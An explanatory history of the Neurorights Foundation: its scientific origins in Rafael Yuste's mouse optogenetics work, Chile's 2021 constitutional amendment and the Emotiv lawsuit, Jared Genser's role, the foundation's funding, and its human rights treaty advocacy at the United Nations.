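# The founding of the Neurorights Foundation by Rafael Yuste and Jared Genser

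## The Columbia workshop, the Neurorights Initiative and Chile, 2017 to 2021

The Neurorights Foundation is a small American nonprofit that campaigns for legal protection of brain activity and the data that devices record from it. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University in New York, founded it with Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer in Washington, and Jamie Daves, an investor. The foundation lobbies the United Nations, national governments and American states for five protections it calls neurorights. Yuste and a circle of scientists and ethicists had worked out most of this programme by about 2018, and a Chilean senator had taken it up by 2019, before Yuste and Genser had founded anything together.

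Yuste defines neurotechnology as "methods or devices or tools to record or change brain activity" (quoted in Hond, 2022, *The Need to Protect the Data in Our Brains*). The oldest such method still in wide use is electroencephalography (EEG), in which sensors on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a machine, so that a person can act without using nerves and muscles. *Neurorights in the Constitution* (Ruiz, Valera and colleagues, 2024) describes paralysed patients who move cursors and wheelchairs this way, and patients with no muscle control left who communicate through electrodes inside the skull. Neural data are information recorded from the activity of a person's nervous system.

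Much of the legal argument depends on whether a device is implanted or worn. Implants require surgery, and regulators treat them as medical devices. The American Food and Drug Administration has approved deep brain stimulators, electrodes that send current into the brain, for Parkinson's disease. Anyone can buy a headset, and most headsets fall outside medical regulation because their makers do not claim to treat disease. Yuste told a Columbia audience that such devices count as consumer electronics, according to the student news site Bwog. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, listed wireless EEG headsets from Emotiv and NeuroSky that people could already use to play games or control a phone. Headsets record through the skull, so their readings are much coarser than those of implants, and Ruiz and colleagues doubt that many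 commercial ones are precise enough to decode anything meaningful.

### The mouse experiment

Yuste traces his interest in the law to a mouse experiment he described to the news site Coda Story. His group set a transparent window into each mouse's skull to observe the visual cortex, which handles sight. One laser recorded which neurons were active, and a second, at a different wavelength, made chosen neurons fire. Stimulating neurons this way, a technique called optogenetics, works only if they carry a light-sensitive protein. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* explains how experimenters hit many cells at once by shaping the beam into a hologram that puts a separate spot of light on each target.

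The mice first learned to lick a juice spout whenever a screen showed high-contrast black and white bars. The researchers recorded the neurons that responded to the bars. Then, with no bars on the screen, they used the laser to make those neurons fire, and the mice licked as if the bars were there. The researchers needed to stimulate only some of the neurons. According to *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, a statistical model picked out cells with a capacity for "pattern completion", meaning that when those few fire, the rest do too.

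From this, Yuste concluded in the talk that Bwog reported that the animal takes the outside manipulation for its own perception. He therefore thinks the technology differs in kind from advertising or a news feed, where people at least know that the influence comes from outside. A lick is weak evidence of what a mouse experiences. There is now better evidence that the laser produces neural activity resembling that of seeing. In a 2026 study, *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, a decoder trained only on mice's responses to real striped images could also classify activity evoked by laser with no image present. The study measured neural activity, so whether the mouse "sees" anything remains an inference.

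Yuste's laboratory published the behavioural result in the journal *Cell* in 2019, two years after the workshop that the experiment is supposed to have prompted. The experiment could still have come first, since such work can take years to reach print, and Yuste, speaking in the mid-2020s, placed the decisive day "about ten years ago". The laboratory had published the groundwork in *Science* in 2016, reporting that repeatedly firing a set of neurons together by laser in awake mice bound them into a new ensemble, a group of cells that afterwards tended to fire together on their own. *Intrinsic excitability mechanisms of neuronal ensemble formation* takes this kind of result as its starting point. Before the workshop, then, it was publicly known that activity could be written into a living cortex, but not yet that this could steer an animal's behaviour.

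By Yuste's account, he went home from the laboratory elated, then realised that people would one day be able to do the same to other people, and did not sleep that night. He also had reason to feel responsible, because in 2011 he and a few colleagues had proposed the project that became the BRAIN Initiative, the federal programme that President Obama launched in 2013 to develop tools for recording and manipulating neural circuits. By 2017 it had put more than $500 million into the field.

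### The Morningside Group

In May 2017 Yuste and Sara Goering, a philosopher at the University of Washington, brought together 25 experts, themselves included, for a three-day meeting at Columbia's Morningside campus, sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. The room had a view of Pupin Hall, where Columbia physicists had worked on the atomic bomb. Yuste often points out that the physicists who built the bomb were also the first to argue for controls on it.

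The participants called themselves the Morningside Group and published their conclusions that November in *Nature*. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering, Agüera y Arcas et al., 2017) describes the group as neuroscientists, neurotechnologists, clinicians, ethicists and machine-intelligence engineers, some of them from Google and the start-up Kernel. Jack Gallant and Jonathan Wolpaw were among the co-authors. The paper cites Gallant's research on decoding brain scans, and Wolpaw co-wrote its source for the case of a paralysed scientist who ran his laboratory through a BCI. Hond's later account adds lawyers, who are not in the paper's list of professions, though several of its proposals are for international law.

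The paper opens with an invented case. A paralysed man controls a robotic arm through an implant. While annoyed with the research team, he crushes a cup and hurts an assistant, and he cannot tell whether the device malfunctioned or responded to his irritation. The paper then sets out four areas of concern.

On privacy and consent, they wanted neural data to stay private unless a person expressly opted in to sharing it. They thought consent alone would not be enough, because data from many willing sharers would allow good guesses about everyone else. They therefore proposed strict limits on selling neural data, modeled on the American ban on selling organs.

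On agency and identity, they cited a man who had used a brain stimulator to treat depression for seven years and no longer knew whether his behaviour came from the device, the illness or himself. They proposed adding clauses protecting identity and agency to international instruments such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They acknowledged that the Declaration is not legally binding, so they also asked for a new convention that would define prohibited acts, with a UN working group to review compliance.

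They feared that augmentation, the use of devices to raise mental or physical abilities above the normal, could lead to social pressure and an arms race between militaries. They asked for guidelines that set limits, but warned that outright bans could drive the technology underground. They also wanted countermeasures against bias to become the norm in machine learning, and wanted likely users of the devices, especially those already marginalised by society, to have a say in the design.

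### From four priorities to five neurorights

The *Nature* paper uses the word "neurorights" once, and only for identity and agency. Within about a year, the word covered the whole list. Columbia News' *Columbia Neuroscientist Rafael Yuste Awarded Eliasson Global Leadership Prize*, about an award he received in 2018, already mentions five "NeuroRights". There are five because Yuste and his colleagues split "agency and identity" in two. The definitions below follow Columbia University's *Data for Good*, with the names that the foundation uses today.

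| Neuroright | What it asks for | Priority in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Privacy for data from neural activity, and strict regulation of their sale, transfer and use | Privacy and consent |
| Personal identity | Limits on technology that disrupts the sense of self or blurs the line between a person's own thinking and outside input | Agency and identity |
| Free will | Control over one's own decisions, without manipulation by neurotechnology | Agency and identity |
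| Fair access to mental augmentation | Global guidelines for just access to devices that enhance the mind | Augmentation |
| Protection from bias | Countermeasures against bias in the devices' machine learning, and user groups' input into design | Bias |

Two of the five neurorights changed in substance. The 2017 paper raised concerns about unequal access to augmentation but called for limits on augmentation itself, whereas the later neuroright was a claim to fair access. The meaning of protection from bias has never quite settled. In Columbia's version it concerns algorithms, in Hond's it means protection from discrimination based on brain data, and Yuste described it to Coda Story as a safeguard against interference in mental activity, which sounds more like free will. A campaign can tolerate this ambiguity, but a legislature has to resolve it to write the right into a statute.

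Marcello Ienca, a bioethicist in Basel, and Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar in Zurich, had published their own list of proposed rights in April 2017, a month before the Morningside Group's workshop. The two efforts appear to be independent, since Goering and Yuste had written an essay on the subject in 2016 and the *Nature* paper does not cite Ienca and Andorno's article. Both build on the idea of "cognitive liberty", which *On Neurorights* traces to writers of the early 2000s who wanted a fundamental right to control one's own consciousness.

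Ienca and Andorno named four rights. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to decide about one's own mental processes, including the freedom to refuse neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects information about mental states from unwanted access. Mental integrity guards against interventions that harm or exploit a person's neural functioning, and psychological continuity protects the persistence of personal identity. These short definitions come from *Neurorights*, a 2026 comparison of legal reforms. The four rights overlap heavily with Yuste's list but leave out fair access to augmentation and protection from bias, the two items on his list that look most like social policy rather than protection for an individual mind.

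### The Neurorights Initiative

In 2018 Yuste won the $50,000 Eliasson Global Leadership Prize from the Tällberg Foundation, an organisation with offices in New York and Sweden. He then set up the Neurorights Initiative at Columbia's Neurotechnology Center, which he directed. Some accounts give 2018 as the Initiative's starting date, but the Neurorights Foundation, which later absorbed it, says it began two years after the workshop, which would be 2019. Besides promoting the five rights, the Initiative drafted a "technocratic oath", modelled on the Hippocratic oath, for engineers, scientists and entrepreneurs in neurotechnology. The oath was voluntary, so Yuste needed politicians to pass binding laws, and he found them in Chile.

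### Chile

According to the Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Chile*, Yuste spoke in January 2018 at the Congreso Futuro, a yearly public event on future technologies sponsored by the Chilean Senate, and a year later met Senator Guido Girardi, who led the Senate's committee on the future. Ruiz and colleagues, who took part in the discussions that followed, quote an account in which Yuste warned the politicians that neurotechnology could already read people's feelings and thoughts, even unconscious ones, directly from the brain. The *Nature* paper had been much more cautious, calling such decoding rudimentary, good enough to tell whether someone was thinking of a person or a car.

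On 7 October 2020 Girardi and four other senators, from left and right, proposed a constitutional amendment. In their motion, included in the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383*, they credited Yuste, Goering and the Morningside Group by name and listed the five neurorights as five new human rights. (The foundation now says it seeks no new human rights, and the question came up again at the United Nations.) The timing helped, because after the mass protests of October 2019 Chile had agreed to hold a referendum on rewriting its constitution. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that some legislators wanted a "maximalist" text containing every conceivable right.

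*Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critical study by three legal scholars (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), reports that the Senate approved the amendment by 37 to 0 and then 39 to 0, and the Chamber of Deputies by 143 to 0 with one abstention. The amendment became law on 25 October 2021, within three years of the scientists meeting Girardi, and made Chile's constitution the first in the world to protect brain activity. The final text left out the scientists' five rights. Legislators had trouble defining words like "mind" and "thoughts", so they settled for a general principle that scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires the law to specially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

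Belisario and colleagues think that even this was superfluous. They argue that the constitution already protected mental integrity and privacy, and that a new way of reading thoughts does not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They also read the near-unanimous votes as a sign that nobody had really debated the matter. That is not quite fair, because Ruiz and colleagues recall that Chilean academics raised this worry about redundancy in meetings with Yuste and the politicians in the years before the vote. But if legislators heard the objection and none of them let it affect their vote, that may be worse than not having debated it.

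### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi himself brought the first test case. He bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv, and used it with the free licence, so he could not export his own recordings, which stayed in Emotiv's cloud. He sued, alleging among other things that hackers could steal the data, that others could trace them back to him, and that Emotiv kept them for research even after a user closed the account. According to *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, by Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, Emotiv argued that Girardi had given express consent and could withdraw it. The company also argued that the research data were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chile's data protection law did not cover.

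On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi. It found violations of his mental integrity and privacy, ordered Emotiv to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to make sure the headset complied with Chilean law. Yuste told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the ruling was "of extreme historical importance".

It is unclear how much of the ruling rests on neurorights. Belisario and colleagues argue that Girardi's ordinary right to have personal data deleted would have been enough, and that the judges relied instead on a law about scientific research on human subjects without explaining how it applied to a headset company. They call the lawsuit a *mise en scène* because the plaintiff was a physician and a sponsor of the amendment who had knowingly accepted the terms he then attacked. Test cases are often arranged this way, and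 the plaintiff can still have a good claim. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues offer a more serious reply. Data protection law covers only data that can identify someone, which is why Emotiv pleaded anonymity. But recordings that nobody can trace to a person today may become traceable later, as happened with tissue samples that hospitals stored before genetic identification existed. The gap is real, but a better data protection law might close it without a constitutional amendment.

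The order to the health authority had little effect. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that the agency examined the Insight in 2024, found that Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and concluded that it was not a medical device and so fell outside the agency's ordinary powers. Girardi got his data deleted, but the headset still had no obvious regulator. No one settled what protection covers a score or profile that software computes from the recordings, such as a rating of the user's stress, although the amendment's wording seems broad enough to include it.

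### The bill that did not pass

Girardi and his allies had intended a second bill, introduced alongside the amendment in 2020, to address such questions. According to Ruiz and colleagues, it would require sellers to register any neurotechnology, medical or not, with the health authority. The authority could restrict uses that influence conduct or extract data without consent. Commercial users would have to consent in writing to each specific application, and if a device harmed a consumer, its producer, importer and administrator would all be liable without proof of fault.

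Doctors and ethicists have objected to this bill more sharply than to the amendment, because it could affect patients. Belisario and colleagues warn that it defines neurotechnology so broadly that it includes deep brain stimulation and electroconvulsive therapy. They also warn that a strict demand for prior consent would exclude people who cannot give it, such as stroke victims, or paralysed patients for whom a BCI might be the only way to communicate. Joseph Fins, a physician and ethicist who was one of the 25 participants in the Columbia workshop and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, published a related criticism in the journal *Neuroethics* in 2022. Fins works on disorders of consciousness, in which patients may be aware but unable to show it. Having their brains read is less of a danger to them than having their awareness go undetected. He argued that the Chilean reform focused on protection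 from interference and neglected what these patients need to regain a place among other people. The bill partly addresses these objections by applying Chile's existing patient consent rules to medical and research uses, but Ruiz and colleagues blame those rules, in force since 2012, for damaging medical research.

Yuste told Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, that some of the criticism of neurorights was "poorly informed". That hardly describes the criticism from Fins, or from the Chilean neuroscientists who had attended the drafting meetings.

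Only the Senate has passed Chile's neurorights bill, although the foundation's page on Chile announces that the country "passes a Neurorights law". Belisario and colleagues thought the bill's revival unlikely, and another 2026 article, *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, calls it stalled. In April 2026, however, a committee of the Chamber of Deputies took it up again and scheduled a session with outside experts, including Yuste.

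## How Genser joined and the foundation was set up, 2020 to 2022

The Chilean legislators who could not turn Yuste's five rights into constitutional text had run into a real weakness. Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg, described it more harshly in *Novel Neurorights* (2022). The Neurorights Initiative had published no papers explaining its rights, he complained, only brief statements on its website and interviews in the press, and this had not stopped it from advising politicians. Yuste never claimed to be an expert on law. He told EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that interviewed both founders for its podcast in 2025, that he had avoided law and human rights his whole life. (His wife, he says in Coda Story's *Who owns the rights to your brain*, works in human rights.)

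Jared Genser is best known for getting political prisoners released, work for which the *New York Times* called him "The Extractor". The Tällberg Foundation's *tis the mind that makes the body rich* (2024) lists among his clients the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, the Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi and the Belarusian activist Ales Bialiatski, all winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. He was previously a management consultant at McKinsey and a partner in the government affairs practice of DLA Piper, a large commercial law firm. He now runs Perseus Strategies, a small public interest firm in Washington.

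Governments that jail critics seldom let their own courts free them, so the prisoners' lawyers look for help abroad. One option is the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, a panel of experts that takes complaints from individuals and publishes opinions on whether a detention breaks international law. The panel cannot free prisoners itself, so a lawyer has to take its opinion to diplomats, legislators and reporters to put pressure on the government. Genser has written books on arbitrary detention, mass atrocity crimes and the UN Security Council. He knew how to get an official interpretation of a treaty and how to use it, which was the expertise Yuste's campaign lacked.

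### The first call

Genser won the Tällberg Foundation's leadership prize in 2020, two years after Yuste. Someone on the award committee thought the two should talk and introduced them, "like a matchmaker", as Yuste told EFF.

They spoke for an hour, and Genser says it was probably his most consequential call in ten years. He had known almost nothing about neurotechnology, and he was surprised by how fast it was developing and how sensitive the data were. He told Coda Story that he thought of *The Matrix* when he heard about the mouse experiment. After the call, he thought he had taken too narrow a view of the human rights problems ahead.

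Yuste already had his programme, so the call changed less for him, but he gained someone who could connect the programme to existing law. Genser saw that the five concerns "map over" to rights in international treaties. Some of these already protected people to a degree, while others would need new interpretation.

Neither man gives a date for the call. Genser's prize points to 2020, and an article the two wrote together soon afterwards supports this. *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, 2021) describes its third author, Stephanie Herrmann, as a law student who expected to graduate in May 2021, so Yuste and Genser must have been working together by early that year.

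### When the foundation began

Genser says that he and Yuste founded the organisation "very shortly thereafter". The documents allow a rough date. In August 2021 the Tällberg Foundation's *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights* presented the two men as partners but credited the five rights to the Initiative at Columbia and did not mention a foundation. The Neurorights Foundation says it was formed before Chile's constitutional amendment, which became law that October.

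Tax records support a date in 2021. Cause IQ's *Neurorights Foundation*, an entry in a database of American nonprofits, lists a filing for the fiscal year that ended in December 2021, so a legal entity existed by then. The same entry gives 2022 as the year of formation, and *Neurorights Foundation Inc*, a page of reproduced tax data, describes the foundation as "established in March 2022". Both dates probably come from the "ruling date" in the government's records, which is the month in which the Internal Revenue Service recognised the foundation as a 501(c)(3), a charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts. Charities usually incorporate before they get this ruling.

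The founders most likely incorporated the foundation in 2021 and received its tax status in March 2022, but the exact date of incorporation is unclear. The foundation's *Neurorights in the United Nations* does not help establish the date, because its list of activities starts in March 2020, when Yuste was still working through the Initiative.

### Who does what

Yuste chairs the board. Jamie Daves, the third co-founder, is treasurer. He runs Everyone, Inc., a venture studio (a company that starts and invests in other companies), and once worked for the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Genser is a co-founder, a board member and the foundation's outside general counsel.

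A general counsel is an organisation's chief lawyer, normally an employee. An outside general counsel does the same job from a separate law firm, which suits a charity too small to hire one. Perseus Strategies has done much more for the foundation than give advice. It lists the foundation's reports among its own publications. By May 2022 Herrmann had become a staff attorney at both organisations, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *Announcement of Virtual Event to Launch Major Publication* (2022). The publication was a review of human rights treaties that she had written with Yuste and Genser, and the announcement went out from Perseus's mailing list. In 2026 the foundation's legal adviser, Ashley Collins, was a Perseus associate.

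In practice, Genser's firm handles the legal half of the foundation's work, which has given a tiny charity experienced human rights lawyers from its first day. The drawback is that the foundation may find it harder than most clients to question its outside lawyer's work or dismiss him, because he helped found it and sits on its board.

The Neurorights Foundation's 2025 staff page, *Meet our people*, lists the three founders as the only board members. By late 2026 the board had three more members, according to the foundation's page *The Board*: Hillary Brill, a technology policy lawyer who had worked at eBay and PayPal; Linda Delgado, a former senior official at the US Department of Agriculture; and Megha Kumar, who runs a firm that advises on digital risk.

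Stephen Damianos, the executive director, has a doctorate in international development from Oxford. He took that post after the founding years; an April 2024 newsletter still listed him as Technology and Human Rights Director (Neurorights Foundation, 2024). He led the foundation's survey of consumer device companies, published that month. Sean Pauzauskie, the medical director, is a hospital neurologist in Colorado. He made the campaign's case to other neurologists in *Protecting Neural Data Privacy* (Pauzauskie, Genser and Yuste, 2024). The Neurorights Foundation's *Staff* also lists Lene Wendland as a senior adviser. She led the UN human rights office's work on business for more than 20 years.

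### Money

Yuste told EFF that he and Genser do this work "pro bono without being compensated". The one detailed tax return on record, for 2023, is consistent with this. Lucido's *Neurorights Foundation Inc*, another summary of the filings, lists four officers (the chairman, treasurer, general counsel and medical director), all unpaid.

That shows what the foundation paid its officers in one year, but not whether it paid Perseus, because fees to an outside firm would not appear as an officer's salary. According to Cause IQ, the foundation spent $101,898 in 2023, but the summaries do not list the recipients. Some of the money may have gone to researchers or to Perseus's junior lawyers. Neither payment would contradict Yuste, who was speaking about himself and Genser.

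The foundation had little money for an organisation that worked with several parliaments and the United Nations. For 2021 and 2022 it filed only the short electronic notice that the tax authority accepts from charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less. In 2023 it took in $125,000, all from grants and donations, and had $23,102 of that left after the year's spending. This is exactly what it owned at the end of the year, so it seems to have started 2023 with nothing.

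The 2023 income of $125,000 is also exactly half of the largest grant on record. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science, awarded that grant of $250,000 in 2022, with Yuste as the responsible investigator. The match suggests, but does not prove, that the 2023 income was an instalment of the grant. If it was, a single donor provided all of that year's income. The grant came from Sloan's programme on public understanding of science, which also sponsors the EFF podcast on which the founders appeared.

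The Sloan Foundation's *Neurorights Foundation, Inc* describes the grant as funding a review of existing consumer neurotechnology products with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit known for testing products, and the creation of privacy and human rights frameworks for brain data. The review fits the company survey that Damianos led, although that survey examined contracts and privacy policies. Perseus describes the survey without mentioning Consumer Reports, so it is unclear how much of the planned collaboration took place.

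The foundation also asks the public for money. Its *Support Us* appeal says that donations pay for symposia, education programmes and workshops, and promises to display the names of donor organisations at future events. The appeal does not say whether the foundation accepts money from the industry it wants to regulate, which the foundation might do well to disclose.

### Columbia, the academics and Werner Herzog

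Yuste's Neurotechnology Center at Columbia remains the foundation's scientific base, and Damianos is a research affiliate there. Łukasz Szoszkiewicz, a Polish human rights lawyer who became the foundation's director of European affairs, had a Fulbright award to work at the center in 2024 and 2025.

A looser group of scholars, the NeuroRights Network, surrounds this base. The Neurorights Foundation's *Academic Supporters* dates the network's formal start to March 2020, before the foundation was set up. Its named supporters include Sara Goering, Yuste's co-organiser in 2017, and Marcello Ienca, whose list of rights had competed with theirs. The network now counts Ienca and Andorno's article among its founding texts, alongside the Morningside Group's. Including both is generous, and perhaps also convenient, since the two lists differ.

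The foundation's most visible partner is the German film director Werner Herzog, who made the brain documentary *Theater of Thought*. The foundation describes the film as a collaboration and says it premiered at the Toronto International Film Festival. The foundation offers free screenings to research groups, medical organisations, schools and government agencies. The charity could not have paid for an advertising campaign, and a film by a famous director is a cheap way to reach officials who would not read a report on treaty law.

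### Two goals and an oath

The first of the foundation's two stated goals is to protect people from misuse of neurotechnology by working the five neurorights into international law, national law and ethical guidelines. The foundation says this means interpreting existing human rights and amending existing laws, and its *Mission* states that "Neurorights are not new human rights." Earlier, in May 2022, the foundation had called for "five new human rights" when it announced its treaty report, and the subtitle of the founders' 2021 article had used the same phrase. The newer position requires much less of governments, which can accept a new interpretation of an existing treaty without negotiating another.

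The second goal is to prevent misuse by having developers take the Initiative's Technocratic Oath. The oath is based on seven principles. Four are standard in medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's own decisions) and justice (treat people fairly). The other three are dignity, privacy and transparency.

There is little sign that anyone in the industry has taken the oath. Columbia University reported in March 2020 that a draft existed. After Chile's amendment, the foundation said in a description of its goals that it was drafting the oath. In late 2026 the Neurorights Foundation's home page mentioned developing "a new ethical code" with companies and investors, but not the oath. The foundation's lists of achievements include laws, reports and the film, but no company that has sworn the oath.

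A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the licence to practise, whatever the legal status of the Hippocratic oath, but a headset designer has no such licence. Although an oath might still influence engineers who want to behave well, the foundation worries more about others.

### Why Genser wants binding law

Genser told EFF that ethical codes and self-regulation by companies are part of the answer, but that the possible harm is too serious to leave to them. The foundation therefore concentrates on hard law, meaning rules that bind governments and companies and that people can enforce.

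Yuste and other scientists explain to officials what devices can already do and what they may do soon. Genser and his colleagues then look for the closest existing legal duty and propose wording that extends it to the brain.

Genser wants two kinds of hard law, treaties and domestic statutes. The most important treaty for him is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and freedom of thought and which the United States has ratified. He argues that once a country ratifies a treaty, the rights in it become part of that country's law and people can enforce them. He also wants domestic statutes because treaties bind states, and a person with a complaint against a headset company needs a law that binds the company. His example is California, where privacy law now lets people demand that a company delete their neural data or stop selling it.

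The first half of this argument is too simple for the United States, Genser's own country. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared that the treaty's rights were not "self-executing", so Americans generally cannot sue under them unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The country also has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN committee that oversees the Covenant. The treaty therefore gives no direct help to an American whose brain data a company has sold. Genser concedes that treaties are not sufficient on their own, but Americans have to rely on a statute for nearly all their protection.

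Treaties are still useful alongside consumer law because those such as the Covenant apply mainly to governments. A privacy statute for businesses does not usually stop the police or the army from reading someone's brain activity. Genser told EFF that he had just spoken on a panel hosted by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and Interpol about possible police uses of neurotechnology. Campaigners can also use a treaty to press a legislature that has done nothing, much as a prisoner's lawyer can use an opinion from the detention panel.

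### How much depends on the forecasts

Mistakes in binding law are harder to correct than mistakes in voluntary codes. An ethics committee can revise a code at its next meeting, but an error in a constitution or an official interpretation of a treaty may last for decades. It therefore matters a good deal whether Yuste is right about the technology and whether Genser repeats his claims accurately.

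Genser overstated a remarkable result when he told EFF that Edward Chang's laboratory in San Francisco can turn thought into text through an implant at 80 words a minute with 95 per cent accuracy. The laboratory's 2023 paper in *Nature* reported a median of 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. The paralysed woman in that study was also silently trying to speak, which is different from having private thoughts.

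By Genser's figures, EEG headsets can now decode 10 or 15 words a minute, with perhaps 40 or 50 per cent accuracy. He suggested in 2025 that wearable devices might perfect this in three or four years. The maker of Muse, a meditation headband, could then use the 100 million hours of recordings it has collected to work out, in words, what its customers had been thinking. Spichak, also writing in 2025, did not expect "mind-reading" devices on the consumer market any time soon.

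Better software can find patterns in old recordings that earlier software missed, but it cannot recover a signal that the sensors never picked up. Progress in AI will therefore not change whether the meditation headbands people have already worn captured enough signal to reconstruct sentences.

Yuste responds to such doubts by arguing that waiting is the greater risk. In 2021 he told the Tällberg Foundation that protection against reading brain activity was "pretty urgent", while devices that write to the human brain were at least a decade or two away, and he wanted the discussion to begin before they arrived. His argument is reasonable for privacy in particular, since nobody can get back data that a company has already sold.

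The campaign also needs the forecasts least when it argues for privacy. Doctors already use EEG to help diagnose epilepsy, so a recording can be sensitive even if no machine ever extracts a sentence from it. The American state laws that the foundation has supported mostly define neural data and add it to the personal data that existing law protects. Columbia University's *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* recommends this "simple legal maneuver" partly because it lets legislators skip long discussions of future scenarios.

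The case for fair access to mental augmentation is much more open to criticism. Yuste's main evidence that augmentation is coming is a 2022 experiment at Boston University in which, by his account, stimulation from outside the skull improved older volunteers' memory by 30 per cent. He called it the first serious case he knew of, but one laboratory result is far from a product that divides society into enhanced and unenhanced people. The foundation nonetheless held a symposium on augmentation in March 2025. Yuste told EFF "We think it's coming" and said augmentation was now the foundation's focus.

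## The case to the United Nations, 2021 to 2026

In early 2021, Yuste, Genser and Herrmann published a plan for the United Nations in *Horizons*, a foreign affairs journal. Yuste and Genser did not yet have a foundation to promote it. The three argued that neurotechnology shares many of its ethical problems, such as data security and fairness, with genomics and artificial intelligence. Only mental privacy and agency, or free will, seemed new to them.

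They thought existing treaties were weak on both. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and Article 18 protects freedom of thought. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the Covenant, has published its official interpretation of each article in a general comment. The three authors wrote that neither comment mentions technology and that the one on privacy does not discuss the privacy of thoughts. They concluded that the world needed new human rights, and proposed the five neurorights.

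The three authors were wrong about the privacy comment. It dates from 1988 and requires laws on personal information held in computers and data banks, and they cited that paragraph themselves the year after making their claim. Their point about thoughts was better, since nobody in 1988 was writing rules for machines that might read thoughts.

The article ended with seven proposals, three of them for the short term. Secretary-General António Guterres and the High Commissioner for Human Rights would create a commission of scientists and lawyers to agree on a definition of neurorights. They would also appoint special advisers to collect good practice and investigate alleged misuse. The commission and the advisers would then regularly consult countries with advanced research programmes, including the United States, China and Russia.

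In the longer term, Yuste and Genser wanted a new treaty or an addition to an existing one, general comments on neurorights, and a special rapporteur. The rapporteur would be an independent expert who visited countries and reported on violations. They also wanted a specialised UN agency for neurotechnology, like those for health and labour.

### The treaty report

A year later, *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) examined seven treaties in detail: the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and the conventions on torture, disability, racial discrimination, women and children. It sorted each treaty's articles into those that already protect people from most misuse of neurotechnology, those that a committee could interpret to do so, and those that do not protect them.

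The authors put few articles in the first group. From the Covenant, they included only Article 1(1), on self-determination, read together with Article 2, which forbids discrimination. They put seven other Covenant articles in the second group, including those on torture, fair trial, privacy and freedom of thought.

Article 1 is an odd choice because it gives the right of self-determination to "all peoples", not to an individual such as a patient whose implant has changed his sense of who he is. The Human Rights Committee has long refused to hear individual complaints under it.

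The paper found that agency was the best protected of the five neurorights, followed by protection from algorithmic bias, because several treaties already contain broad language about free will and discrimination. Identity was the least protected. The treaties use words such as "conscience", or refer to a child's identity, but no treaty or general comment defines them well enough to show what would count as disrupting a person's sense of self. The paper also found that broad provisions are easier to apply to new technology than detailed ones, so an old treaty like the 1965 convention on racial discrimination can be easier to extend than a newer one.

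The finding on agency is hard to reconcile with the *Horizons* article. In 2021 the article presented agency as one of the two gaps that showed the need for new rights, but by 2022 agency was the neuroright that existing law protected best. The change looks like progress because it came from a close reading of the treaties, but it removed half of the original argument.

Other parts of the report are less careful. It claims a growing consensus around the five neurorights and lists documents that supposedly all reflect them. One is the Tshwane Principles, which concern government secrecy and date from 2013, four years before the Morningside Group met. Both the article and the report also describe a device from the MIT Media Lab as an implant that turned human thoughts into text. The device is worn on the face and picks up muscle signals in the jaw, not brain activity, when the wearer silently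 says words. The mistake is unfortunate because the report asks the UN to distinguish implanted devices from worn ones.

The main recommendation was that the committees overseeing the treaties write or revise general comments. Genser and his co-authors describe these comments as binding on every state that has joined the treaty, but only the treaty itself is binding. A general comment is the committee's opinion of what the treaty means, which courts often respect and governments sometimes reject. They also suggested a high-level panel under the Secretary-General, a non-binding declaration by the General Assembly, and a code of conduct for companies. They no longer asked for a new treaty straight away, saying the UN should first see how well the other measures worked.

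Columbia News' *New Report Promotes Innovation and Protects Human Rights in Neurotechnology* (2022) said the report was "commissioned by the U.N. secretary general", which is almost certainly a mistake. The authors write that the foundation talked to senior UN officials and then "proposed" the analysis itself, and Columbia News offers no evidence of a commission. The report therefore shows only that the founders offered the UN legal advice, and doesn't establish that the UN wanted it.

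### A confession without pain

The report's most useful example concerns police interrogation. Under the Convention against Torture, an official commits torture by intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, for a purpose such as getting a confession. Genser and colleagues say officials would be committing torture if they forced a suspect to have an implant to coerce a confession.

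But the police might instead use a headset that extracts the same confession without injury, trauma or mental suffering. The official, the intention and the purpose would be the same, but nobody would have suffered severely, so the act might not be torture, or even the lesser category of "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". The paper raises the concern that this would give the police a reason to choose the painless device.

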